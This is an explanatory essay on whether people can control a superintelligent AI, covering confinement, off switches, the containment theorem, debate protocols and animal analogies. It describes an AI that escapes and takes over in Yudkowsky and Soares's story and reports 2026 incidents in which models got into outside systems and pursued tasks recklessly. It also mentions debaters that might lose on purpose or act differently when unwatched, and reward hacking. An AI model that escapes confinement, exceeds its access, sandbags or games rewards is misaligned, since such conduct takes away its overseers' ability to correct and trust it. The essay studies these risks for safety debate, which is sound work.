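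In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus points out that people could have stopped Sable at every obstacle it gets past, for example with better security at AI companies and biology laboratories. Sable might also face billions of other AI agents, some working for people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side either.

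In the story, the AI Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no serious safety testing and nobody suspects a rogue AI. Kraus called such complacency implausible in December 2025. By November 2026, when Alpöge released the Lean-certified proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude, outside evaluators were working inside AI companies. The story was too pessimistic about how closely people would be watching AI by the time it could help prove the hypothesis, but they may not be able to see what matters once the machines are much better.

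### Boxes, rules and off switches

Some people hoped to avoid the conflict by confining the machine. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could surround a superhuman machine with rules or physical barriers, examine what it produced and use the results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only limited contact with their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He thought a prisoner in that position could surely, over a few years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

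The comparison leaves out that people can pause a computer program. If they stop it after every answer and restart it only when they have finished thinking, it doesn't get the extra years to think. They can also refuse any answer they have no safe way to check. A machine that produced only formal proofs could be very useful to mathematicians who didn't trust it at all. But most customers want advice, or an agent that books flights and writes software, and an agent with a web browser is not well confined. Vinge's conclusion is more convincing as a prediction about what people will choose to build than as a claim about what is possible.

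He similarly thought that building rules into the machine's mind would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, and competition would favour the dangerous version. He also expected laws against superhuman machines to fail, since they would only ensure that somebody else built one first. His argument about rules depends on safety always reducing ability by more than customers will accept. But companies pay for reliability, and a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The argument is more worrying in a close race, where even a few months' delay might seem too long.

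Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control less extreme machines without aligning them, and that this doesn't "even seem particularly hard". Auditors could examine a system before its release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring could alert people when it started to behave strangely. AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are valuable while AI is close to the human level, partly because they give people time to find better ones. It doubts they would work against a superintelligence with hostile aims, much as a good password is enough to protect most people's email but probably won't keep out a determined intelligence agency.

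The two sides are partly talking about different machines. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but they decline to predict what comes after. They also admit they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds.

A machine that wanted the best result for people, but wasn't sure what that was, might have a reason to let them switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues made this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a machine is considering an action that would be worth either +10 or −10 to people, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is good. If it acts, the expected value is 6 − 4, or 2. If it first lets a person who knows whether the action is good decide whether to switch it off, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 6.

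The machine's reason to ask weakens as it becomes more certain and people become less reliable. If the person makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, asking is still worth 5. But if the machine is also 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and asking only 8.9. A superintelligence would often be very sure, perhaps with good reason. The method also assumes that the machine already cares about what people want, which MIRI thinks developers can't guarantee.

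In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real outside systems during security tests. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, it judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. The paper *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* suggests that an agent may be able to explain what harm an action would cause but give that knowledge little weight after a long effort to get past an obstacle.

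These incidents show that confinement can fail by accident well before anyone builds a superintelligence, though people could still stop and correct the systems involved. How long people keep that ability depends partly on how fast the systems think, since 35 seconds would feel like more than a year to Vinge's prisoner.

An off switch can also become too dangerous to use. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from the manifesto of the terrorist Ted Kaczynski that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. If AI systems ran the electricity grid and the hospitals, even a working switch might be useless, because using it could cut off power and medical care.

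### The containment theorem

Some researchers have tried to prove that control is impossible. Bostrom described several ways to control a superintelligence, including isolating it, giving it poor hardware and setting tripwires that shut it down. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) concluded that no such strategy could be guaranteed to work. A journal published a later version in 2021.

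Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary uses the procedure to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, either answer will be wrong, so the procedure can't exist.

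Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to rule out a perfect harm detector, which would take any program and any input and always say correctly whether running them would harm people. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, so it can't harm anyone.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
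3. HaltHarm does harm if T stops, and does no harm if T runs forever.
4. A perfect harm detector that examined HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. The same method would work for every T and I, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, there is no perfect harm detector.

For example, T might search through the odd numbers for one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. To know whether HaltHarm was dangerous, the detector would have to know whether such an odd number exists, a question that mathematicians have worked on for centuries. Running the program does not help, because the test never ends if T never stops, and a test that is not isolated could cause the harm it was supposed to prevent.

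To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program that a computer can run, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. An old laptop connected to dangerous machinery also meets both conditions, so the proof doesn't depend on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues come close to saying this when they note that people run billions of programs on connected computers without any formal guarantee that one won't start a nuclear war, yet are confident for practical purposes that this won't happen. It is reasonable to doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but the theorem is not a reason for that doubt.

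The theorem is also about a detector that has to handle every possible program. It leaves open whether someone can prove that a particular program is safe. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Developers can look for a program that comes with a proof instead of accepting whatever program they are given.

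An example that Alfonseca and colleagues chose has since shown that particular cases can be solved even when no general method exists. A busy beaver is the simple program that, among all those of a given size that eventually stop, writes the most marks. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, the record for one small size was held by a program that two researchers had found in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 rivals seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers finished ruling out the rivals and proved that the 1989 program was the busy beaver for its size, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

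A detector could also be cautious and block any program it cannot prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if people can block it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise, which rules out false alarms as well as missed dangers. Suppose a cautious detector examines 1,000 programs, of which 100 are harmful, and clears only the 600 it can prove safe. It lets no harm through, but it also blocks 300 harmless programs. The theorem implies that no detector can avoid both false alarms and missed dangers for all possible programs. A detector that blocks everything misses no dangers, so the practical question is how much useful work a safe detector would let through.

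Alfonseca and colleagues expect people to have very little control over a superintelligence. Formal proofs of safety work for narrow jobs such as scheduling trains, but a machine meant to fight epidemics and poverty needs information about the whole world and freedom to act on it. This is a better argument than their theorem. Defining harm may be the hardest part. Their proof assumes that the programmers have already done this perfectly, but nobody knows how to write a definition that covers everything a machine might do to a society.

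### Can an AI be both safe and obedient?

Yampolskiy makes a broader argument against control. He defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He divides control into four kinds and illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
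| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to a gym because exercise would do them good |

With each row down the table, the car relies more on its own judgement and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that people can have safety or control, or some of each, but never both in full.

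To show that explicit control must fail, he imagines giving a machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. This paradox is a poor test of control, because people need a machine to follow orders that make sense. Generals control their armies even though no soldier could carry out that order either.

Yampolskiy also argues against delegated control. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people might have values we would hate. A machine that served them would override us, so we would not be in control and might not be safe. The objection is strongest if the machine jumps straight to the final result. If it had to get people's agreement at each stage, they could refuse to go further, though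 a superintelligence might be very good at getting them to agree.

Another argument comes from the study of regulators such as thermostats. The cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby held that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the variety of disturbances it faces. He and Roger Conant also proved that, under certain conditions, a good regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that because people can't model a superintelligence, they can't control one.

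How much detail the model needs depends on what people want to control. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules. Ashby's limit also assumes that each response works differently against each disturbance. If cutting the power would stop a machine whatever it was doing, that one response would be enough for any number of plans. It is difficult to make sure that cutting the power still works, and to get anything useful from a machine that people can only switch on and off.

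Yampolskiy also raises the problem of malicious users. A machine that obeys everyone will obey criminals, but making it refuse criminals means it will sometimes refuse law-abiding people too. Banks and pharmacies face the same tradeoff, and most people can live with the result. Yampolskiy is right that solving the problem for one machine would not solve it for others, since somebody else could build a machine without the safeguards.

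Yampolskiy accepts that people can make AI safer, but he thinks this is not enough when human survival is at stake. This view treats all risks as equal. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe from 50 per cent to 1 per cent would matter enormously, even though 1 per cent would still be frightening.

### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

Some results in computer science also favour the weaker side. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed the idea of an interactive proof, in which a verifier with modest computing power questions a prover who may have unlimited power and may be lying. The best-known example involves graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if moving the dots, without breaking or adding lines, can turn one into the other.

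A hexagon and two separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot, but they are different graphs. This is easy to see with six dots. With 50 dots there are about 3 × 10^64 ways to rearrange them, so a verifier can't try them all. Good algorithms exist for checking whether two graphs are the same, but the verifier doesn't need one.

Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs are different. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one, shuffles its dots, shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. The verifier repeats the test with a new coin toss each time, so a prover making a false claim has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of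 passing 20 rounds.

Somebody who can't tell two wines apart could test an expert in the same way. The person checking doesn't have to be clever, and greater intelligence doesn't help a cheating prover, because the shuffled graph holds no clue to how the coin landed. The test works only if the prover can't see the coin toss.

The method works for much more than graph problems. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation took. A verifier can therefore check some answers that it could not have found in the lifetime of the universe. This is a counterexample to the idea that a weaker mind can never check a stronger one.

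### Debate between AIs

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei tried to extend this hope to questions in ordinary language. They proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. A superhuman system might be able to fool the person, but the other system would be equally capable and would have a reason to point out the deception.

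Suppose an AI system submits a plan for a dam that depends on a million separate claims, and a rival system says that the dam will collapse. No judge could check a million claims. But the first system can divide its case into ten parts, and the rival can say which part contains the mistake. The first system then divides that part into ten, and so on. After six rounds only one claim is left, perhaps about the strength of a bolt, and the judge can check it. Irving and his colleagues showed that, with ideal players, a judge with limited computing power could settle the same very large class of problems that Shamir's result covers.

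They tried a small version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture. When two AI players chose which pixels to reveal, each arguing for a different digit, the judge's accuracy rose from 59 to 89 per cent. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models debated questions about a story the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent without a debate. These results are encouraging, but the debaters' advantage was mainly that they could see something the judge couldn't. It is harder to test debates in which the judge has the same information but can't follow the reasoning.

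Debate can also go wrong in theory. A dishonest system might offer an argument with a million steps and a mistake somewhere that neither system can find. The honest system may be sure the conclusion is false, but it can't tell the judge where the mistake is. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different game, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. The first system can then challenge an estimate it thinks is too high or too low.

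The estimator now has to give probabilities that its opponent can't show to be wrong, rather than find the hidden mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest player can win this game without far more computing power than its opponent. One assumption is that a very slight change in the estimates doesn't completely change the answer. A long mathematical proof can fail that condition, because one false step out of a million may invalidate it.

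Both systems also need training that makes them play to win, and if they are copies of one model with the same bad aim, either might lose on purpose. The proofs describe good strategies for the game, but they don't guarantee that a particular neural network will learn one, or that it will behave the same way when no judge is watching.

Even if two systems debated perfectly, the judge would need to be able to settle the question left at the end. Claims such as "these graphs are different" and "this bolt can carry five tonnes" have exact meanings, but "this plan is good for people" has no formal statement. In a debate about pension reform, a judge could check the systems' arithmetic and perhaps their forecasts of how long people will live. The last disagreement might then be about how much young workers should give up for retired ones. A judge could not settle that by calculation, however many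 parts the question was divided into.

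## Humans as ants: the comparison with animals

People use comparisons with animals to support four different claims about superintelligence, and each claim has obvious exceptions in how people live with animals now. For example, someone who doubts that a weak judge could supervise a superintelligence may ask how well an ant could supervise a human.

| Claim about a superintelligence | Comparison | A case where the claim fails |
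|---|---|---|
| It would be indifferent to us. | An engineer whose dam floods an anthill | A dog owner who pays for the dog's operation |
| Our fate would depend on it. | Gorillas, whose survival depends on people | Ants in a remote forest, which need nothing from people |
| We could not understand what it was doing. | A chimpanzee looking at a skyscraper | A sheepdog that knows where the shepherd wants the flock |
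| It would not be our tool. | Humans, who are not the tools of rabbits | A cat owner who gets up at five because the cat is hungry |

A dog doesn't understand what an operation is, but its owner still cares about the dog. So even if humans couldn't understand a superintelligence, it wouldn't follow that the superintelligence would be indifferent to them.

### The flooded anthill

Stephen Hawking used the anthill comparison in October 2015 while answering questions on Reddit (reprinted in Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). A teacher had complained that the media presented Hawking's worry as a fear of "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the media often got it wrong, and wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who can flood an anthill without hating ants. Hawking used almost the same words in his last book,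 according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

The anthill comparison shows that a machine could do great harm without hatred, but it doesn't explain why the machine's goals would leave people out. Hawking had a separate argument for that, which he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. It relies on the same reasoning about survival and resources that MIRI uses and has the same limits.

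The ants also had no part in choosing the engineer. If they had designed him, decided what he should want and tested him for years before putting him in charge of a dam, the flood would have been the result of their own terrible mistake. People could make the same mistake with AI, but they have chances to avoid it that the ants didn't have. Hawking asked researchers to start using those chances decades before anyone switched on a powerful machine.

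Ants have done very well despite human indifference. Entomologists estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion are alive, about 2.5 million for each person. They survive in such numbers because a dam floods only one valley, and people have no use for most of the places where ants live. Whether a machine's indifference would be fatal to people depends on how much of the world its projects took up, which can't be inferred from the comparison with ants.

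### Why people don't trade with ants

Some people hope that a powerful AI would trade with humans rather than take what it wanted. A common reply is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this reply misunderstands why we don't.

Grace calculates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, a colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes or look for leaks behind walls, which is awkward for people. Nobody can force ants to do any of this. She argues that people don't hire ants because people can't tell them what the job is or what it pays. An ant may also lack the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes earlier.

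AI systems can already talk to people, so the communication barrier between humans and ants wouldn't exist between machines and humans. A machine also wouldn't have to share its most advanced ideas to make a deal. If Hawking's engineer could tell the ants to leave the valley by Friday and offer them honey on the next hill, both sides would gain.

Grace concedes that the comparison is too favourable to people in another way, because ants can do many things that humans can't, while AI may eventually do everything that humans can. Communication makes trade possible, but it doesn't guarantee that AI will still want anything people can sell. Horses understood enough of what people wanted to be valuable workers, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries took over their work.

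### The gorillas

According to the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but people owe their dominant position to their cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and he argues that people's fate would come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

Stuart Russell named this worry the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A Cato Institute review quotes his account, in which the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago. "How do gorillas feel about this?" he asks. The worry goes back at least to a 1951 lecture, quoted in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control. Russell defines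 power as the ability to achieve your objectives whatever others want or do, and by that definition a gorilla has almost no power over whether loggers clear its forest.

Gorillas depend on humans, which can turn out well or badly for them. Some people kill gorillas illegally while others work hard to save them, according to an essay published by the American radio station WUNC (2014). The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes gorillas as "at the edge of annihilation". But mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, largely because rangers and vets protect them. Their recovery could still end if people stopped paying for it.

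Gorillas are much closer to people in intelligence than ants are, but they have suffered far more from human success, so a larger gap in intelligence doesn't always mean a worse fate. Gorillas are vulnerable because they need large areas of forest that people also want, and because a female usually has only one baby about every four years. People are also large, slow to reproduce and dependent on a lot of land, so gorillas are a closer comparison than ants in this respect.

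In Russell's story, the ancestors that gorillas share with humans created humanity without knowing what their descendants would become. They did not train the first humans or choose their goals. People do train AI systems, and the summary of Bostrom's book calls this humanity's one advantage: "we get to make the first move".

In a 2015 talk, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had never used humanity's off switch, and pretended to choke to show that the human body has one. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. Unlike the chimpanzees, however, AI developers control the off switch before the machine becomes dangerous, although they could lose this advantage once it is running in many places.

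### Intelligence, culture and power

The gorilla comparison is part of a more general argument that AI would be a second species more capable than ours. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* divides this argument into premises and lists objections to them, including that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them, and that a calculator is better than everyone at sums but doesn't dominate anyone.

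Those examples show that having more intelligence, or more of one kind of it, is not enough for dominance. They are weaker evidence about a machine that is better than people at planning, persuasion and science all at once. In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) argues that people gained control because their intelligence allows them to coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He expects AI eventually to become better than people at the tasks involved.

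The most serious objection is that individual brains don't explain much of human power. Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and can beat them at some video games. A human brain is roughly three times as large but achieves little by itself. People became powerful by learning from one another, cooperating and improving the tools their ancestors left them. Most of this happened long after the human brain had evolved. A child born 50,000 years ago could presumably have learned physics if anybody had been able to teach it.

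Vinding concludes that a better brain in a single machine would not produce a comparable leap, so he thinks a sudden takeover by one AI system is unlikely. His argument and Chollet's similar one are stronger when applied to an isolated machine than to an AI company's systems. If human power comes from culture, AI may even gain power quickly, because it has learned much of that culture from its training data.

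Human history also shows that one group can gain control over another without being more intelligent. The Spanish who conquered Mexico had the same kind of brain as the Aztecs, but they had steel, horses, local allies and diseases to which the Aztecs had no immunity. Cases like this weaken the claim that intelligence explains dominance. But they also suggest that people could lose control to machines that were only slightly more intelligent, or that had other advantages.

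In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (September 2026), the writer Mike Brock complains that the comparison assumes what it should establish. It depicts people as helpless without identifying which capacities would make them so. He wants anyone who uses it to say what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who might oppose it. He is annoyed by the version that treats a machine that is better at a task as generally smarter, and a generally smarter machine as able to pursue a future of its own choosing.

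Brock also asks what people mean by intelligence. François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while Bostrom means something closer to skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. A high score on familiar tasks might be poor evidence of intelligence in either sense.

People who use the comparison often admit that it proves little. In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called the second species argument "very far from airtight logic". He still likes it as an intuition pump (a thought experiment that makes an idea easy to grasp) and often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. Ngo adds the premises that the comparison leaves out, including that AI systems will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals and that those goals will by default differ from what humans want.

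Brock's criticism is therefore right about a podcast guest who mentions gorillas without arguing further, but not about Ngo, who uses the comparison to introduce an argument and then defends each step. The comparison shows only that, at least once, one species' abilities have given it control over whether other species survive, without anyone intending it. This is a good answer to people who think intelligence has nothing to do with power, but it doesn't show how much power a particular machine would have.

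Brock also distinguishes a goal in the engineering sense from a goal that somebody consciously cares about. But logging would endanger gorillas just as much if the loggers didn't consciously care about anything.

### The chimpanzee and the skyscraper

Tim Urban (2015), in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a widely read essay on his blog Wait But Why, used chimpanzees to argue that humans could not understand a superintelligence. A chimpanzee can become familiar with people and skyscrapers, but it will never understand that people built the skyscrapers, and it sees anything that large as part of nature. As with Vinge's dog, a faster brain wouldn't help it understand.

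Urban arranges animals on a staircase of intelligence. He argues that a machine two steps above people would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, and that we couldn't understand its work even if it tried to explain. A machine near the top would be "to us as we are to ants", and could spend years trying to teach us the simplest thing it knew and still fail. Hawking made a similar comparison with snails. But the staircase is a drawing, and Urban has no measurement to show that each step above people would be as hard to understand from below as the step from chimpanzees to people.

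Vinding replies that the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans is a step from zero to one. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language or physics, while people have both and can predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A superintelligence could improve those predictions, but people have already made the step from no physics to some.

He quotes related arguments from two writers. The economist Robin Hanson rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, because people can think abstractly and have sciences of mind, including neuroscience and computer science. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, considers a "Matrioshka brain", an imaginary computer that surrounds a star and uses all its energy. Naam argues that people can already calculate limits on how much computing it could do. They also know that signals between two such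 brains would take years, because nothing travels faster than light, and can predict that programs inside one would probably compete, since even its resources would be finite.

People could know the physical limits on a superintelligence, whereas no chimpanzee knows anything comparable about New York, so Hanson and Naam have a good answer to Urban's strongest claim. But this general knowledge may not be very useful. Someone who understands how banks work, and even how much electricity their computers use, may not know that a particular bank will fail on Monday. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's limits might still not understand what it was doing to them.

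The step from having no language to having it may also not be the last of its kind. Before anybody had language, nobody could have said that it was missing. If people now lack something equally important, they would not be able to say so either.

Vinding also questions the idea that all humans are close together on any scale of intelligence and that machines will soon be far above them. In chess, an early beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, reached 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3,600. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen would then be more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfection. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

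This is good evidence that the human range is wide in chess, but weaker evidence that there is little room above the best humans. Rating lists for chess programs already include some above 3,600, though these ratings come from games between programs and may not match human ratings. Chess also has an unusual ceiling that inventing medicines or running a company does not. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is probably a draw, so even a perfect player can't do better than that against a very good one.

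### The tools of rabbits

Good called his ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more "than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

But rabbits never built people to do a job, as people build machines. Whether one being serves another depends on what it wants as well as on which of them is cleverer. Parents get up in the night for a baby far less intelligent than they are, because evolution gave them a strong attachment to their children. A machine whose main goal was to help people might serve them in the same way. The comparison with rabbits assumes that the machine has aims of its own, but alignment research is trying to influence what those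 aims are. Vinge's claim is easier to defend if he means only that a very capable machine won't stay obedient just because somebody labelled it a tool.

He also saw that low status can take many forms. He suggested that physical extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and told readers to think of "the different ways we relate to animals". The size of a species' population is a poor test of how well off it is. Chickens far outnumber gorillas, but most of them live in conditions that few people would accept for themselves.

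In a much happier version, machines might treat people kindly and give them what Vinge called "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". People could live comfortably like that for centuries and discover that they weren't in charge only when they gave an order the machines refused.

### Humans who work for ants

Writers usually use the comparison to warn that alignment might fail. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what would happen if it succeeded. He suspects that a superintelligence would have options no human has imagined. Since nobody can give an example of such an option, he imagines humans whom ants have somehow aligned with the ants' interests, and writes short memoirs for these humans.

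Conitzer assumes that alignment is technically possible and sets aside whether the human servants deserve their freedom. He also assumes that the ants don't enhance their own brains, which corresponds to people not merging with AI. Most importantly, he takes alignment to mean doing what the ants want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. Humans who just did what they thought best for the ants would not be aligned, because the ants would have no say in what happened. Conitzer admits that the story is absurd in many ways, and that AI, unlike a human, is made by its masters. He thinks these differences don't matter, because he is asking what successful alignment would look like, not how to achieve it.

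In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and throw spears at anteaters. They do only work the ants understand, so they have never studied disease. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans do not know what to do and carry on with their usual tasks.

The second memoir gives humans more freedom and a reward for killing anteaters near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside the ants, and then spear them for the satisfaction. Some anteaters eat a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans, but the system maximises their satisfaction on average. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In the usual examples, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips, people can see afterwards what they should have expected. The ants, however, could not have foreseen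 the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them even afterwards.

The next three memoirs prevent such surprises by restricting what the humans may do, and in each of them a fungus destroys many colonies:

- In the third, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but they help the ants only in the old ways. They identify the fungus and don't act on what they know. As the colonies collapse, there are fewer bridges to build, so the humans have more time to study. An AI system that learned only to copy human demonstrations might behave like this.
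- In the fourth, the humans may only inform the ants. They learn to communicate where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. This corresponds to AI that only answers questions, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025.
- In the fifth, the humans may use their own theories, but only to take actions an ant would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony. An antifungal drug is forbidden because no ant could understand it.

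Unlike ants, which have no trials, regulators or records, people can get around these three failures by testing things they don't understand. A patient can take a drug without understanding it because a trial has shown that patients who took it lived longer than those who didn't. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. People could similarly let a machine do something they didn't understand, as long as they could test the result on a small scale and stop if it went badly. Testing would be much less useful for a plan that affected the whole world at once, or whose results took a century to appear.

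In the sixth memoir, the Ant Hill is sacred, and the humans may do anything except change the core features of the ants' lives. They have filled Mars with laboratories and are taking over other planets to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and volcanoes. They also plan to move the Earth as the sun ages. The ants know none of this. Conitzer accepts that some people would be content with this arrangement. But he worries about devoting the whole universe to protecting one species on one planet, and he thinks the ants might have liked to live on other planets too, even if that meant slightly different anthills.

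People could avoid some of this rigidity by keeping the right to change what was sacred, much as countries amend their constitutions. They would still have to know the alternatives, and the machine would have to describe those in terms they understood.

The last memoir is by a junior spaceship engineer. He works under the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which decides what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council has concluded, after some controversy, that some ants would want to travel at nearly the speed of light. Time would pass more slowly for them, so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer links this to proposals, including Russell's, for AI that is uncertain about what people want and learns from their behaviour.

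He doubts that the Council's question has an answer. An ant that understood relativity would be so different from an ordinary ant that its wishes might reveal nothing about what ordinary ants want. Yudkowsky's proposal to do what people would want if they knew more has the same problem. If the Council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own ideas of what was good for them rather than the ants' own.

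The problem already exists in a mild form for people. Conitzer mentions the example of people who care what happens to ghosts. A machine that knew there were no ghosts could not do what these people wanted, so it would have to guess what they would care about if they knew the truth.

Conitzer finds no version of alignment completely satisfactory, and concludes that the problem may be "philosophy-complete". The idea comes from computer science, where solving a complete problem would also solve every other problem in its class. Aligning a superintelligence well might require answers to all the main questions of philosophy, including whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence would be more likely than people to discover them, and perhaps people could leave more decisions to it. But Conitzer asks whether people would accept its answer if the right thing were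 to let humanity die out and fill the universe with lizards.

He doesn't think the work is hopeless. Computer scientists know of no fast method that always finds the shortest route for a delivery van with hundreds of stops, but they have methods that find very good ones. Reasonably good alignment might also be possible, perhaps after long reflection and with help from AI that isn't yet superhuman. "Completely satisfactory" is a demanding standard, and no human government meets it either.

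### How large a gap?

The comparison in the memoirs depends on an enormous gap between people and ants, because their ants can't understand an explanation however patiently it is given. By one crude measure, a human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, which is less than three times as many as a gorilla's but more than 300,000 times as many as an ant's. An argument that works for ants may therefore fail for a machine that is no further above people than people are above gorillas.

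Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers don't have the larger gap in mind, and he looks for good reasons to study something more modest. One reason is that there may be "not much further to go". A superintelligence might understand every subject as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its reasoning with enough effort and still contribute usefully to decisions.

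This could be true if human intelligence were already near a peak, but Conitzer finds that implausible because humans appeared so recently. He has more sympathy for a view close to Deutsch's, that language and culture let people keep extending their understanding, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that this has no limit. He offers quantum physics as some evidence of a limit, since people still have no good intuitive grasp of the theory a century after its discovery. The example is not very strong, because physicists are in a much better position than ants facing a fungus. They calculate with quantum theory extremely well and have used it to design lasers and computer chips.

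Conitzer considers it more realistic that AI will be far ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others. Such a system might design and release an organism that killed everyone, even if it could not develop new scientific theories or keep itself running for more than a year. The cause could be an accident, a malicious order or competition between developers. Such a disaster may happen before anyone can build a true superintelligence, so he thinks it makes sense to study methods that would work only on these more limited systems.

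AI that imitates people very well but understands little could still be dangerous, either because it is fast and exists in many copies or because it gradually damages something society depends on. Conitzer imagines that such a system might never make a real conceptual breakthrough in science. That description fits the AI of late 2026 less well than earlier models, now that experts have found new ideas in some of its proofs.

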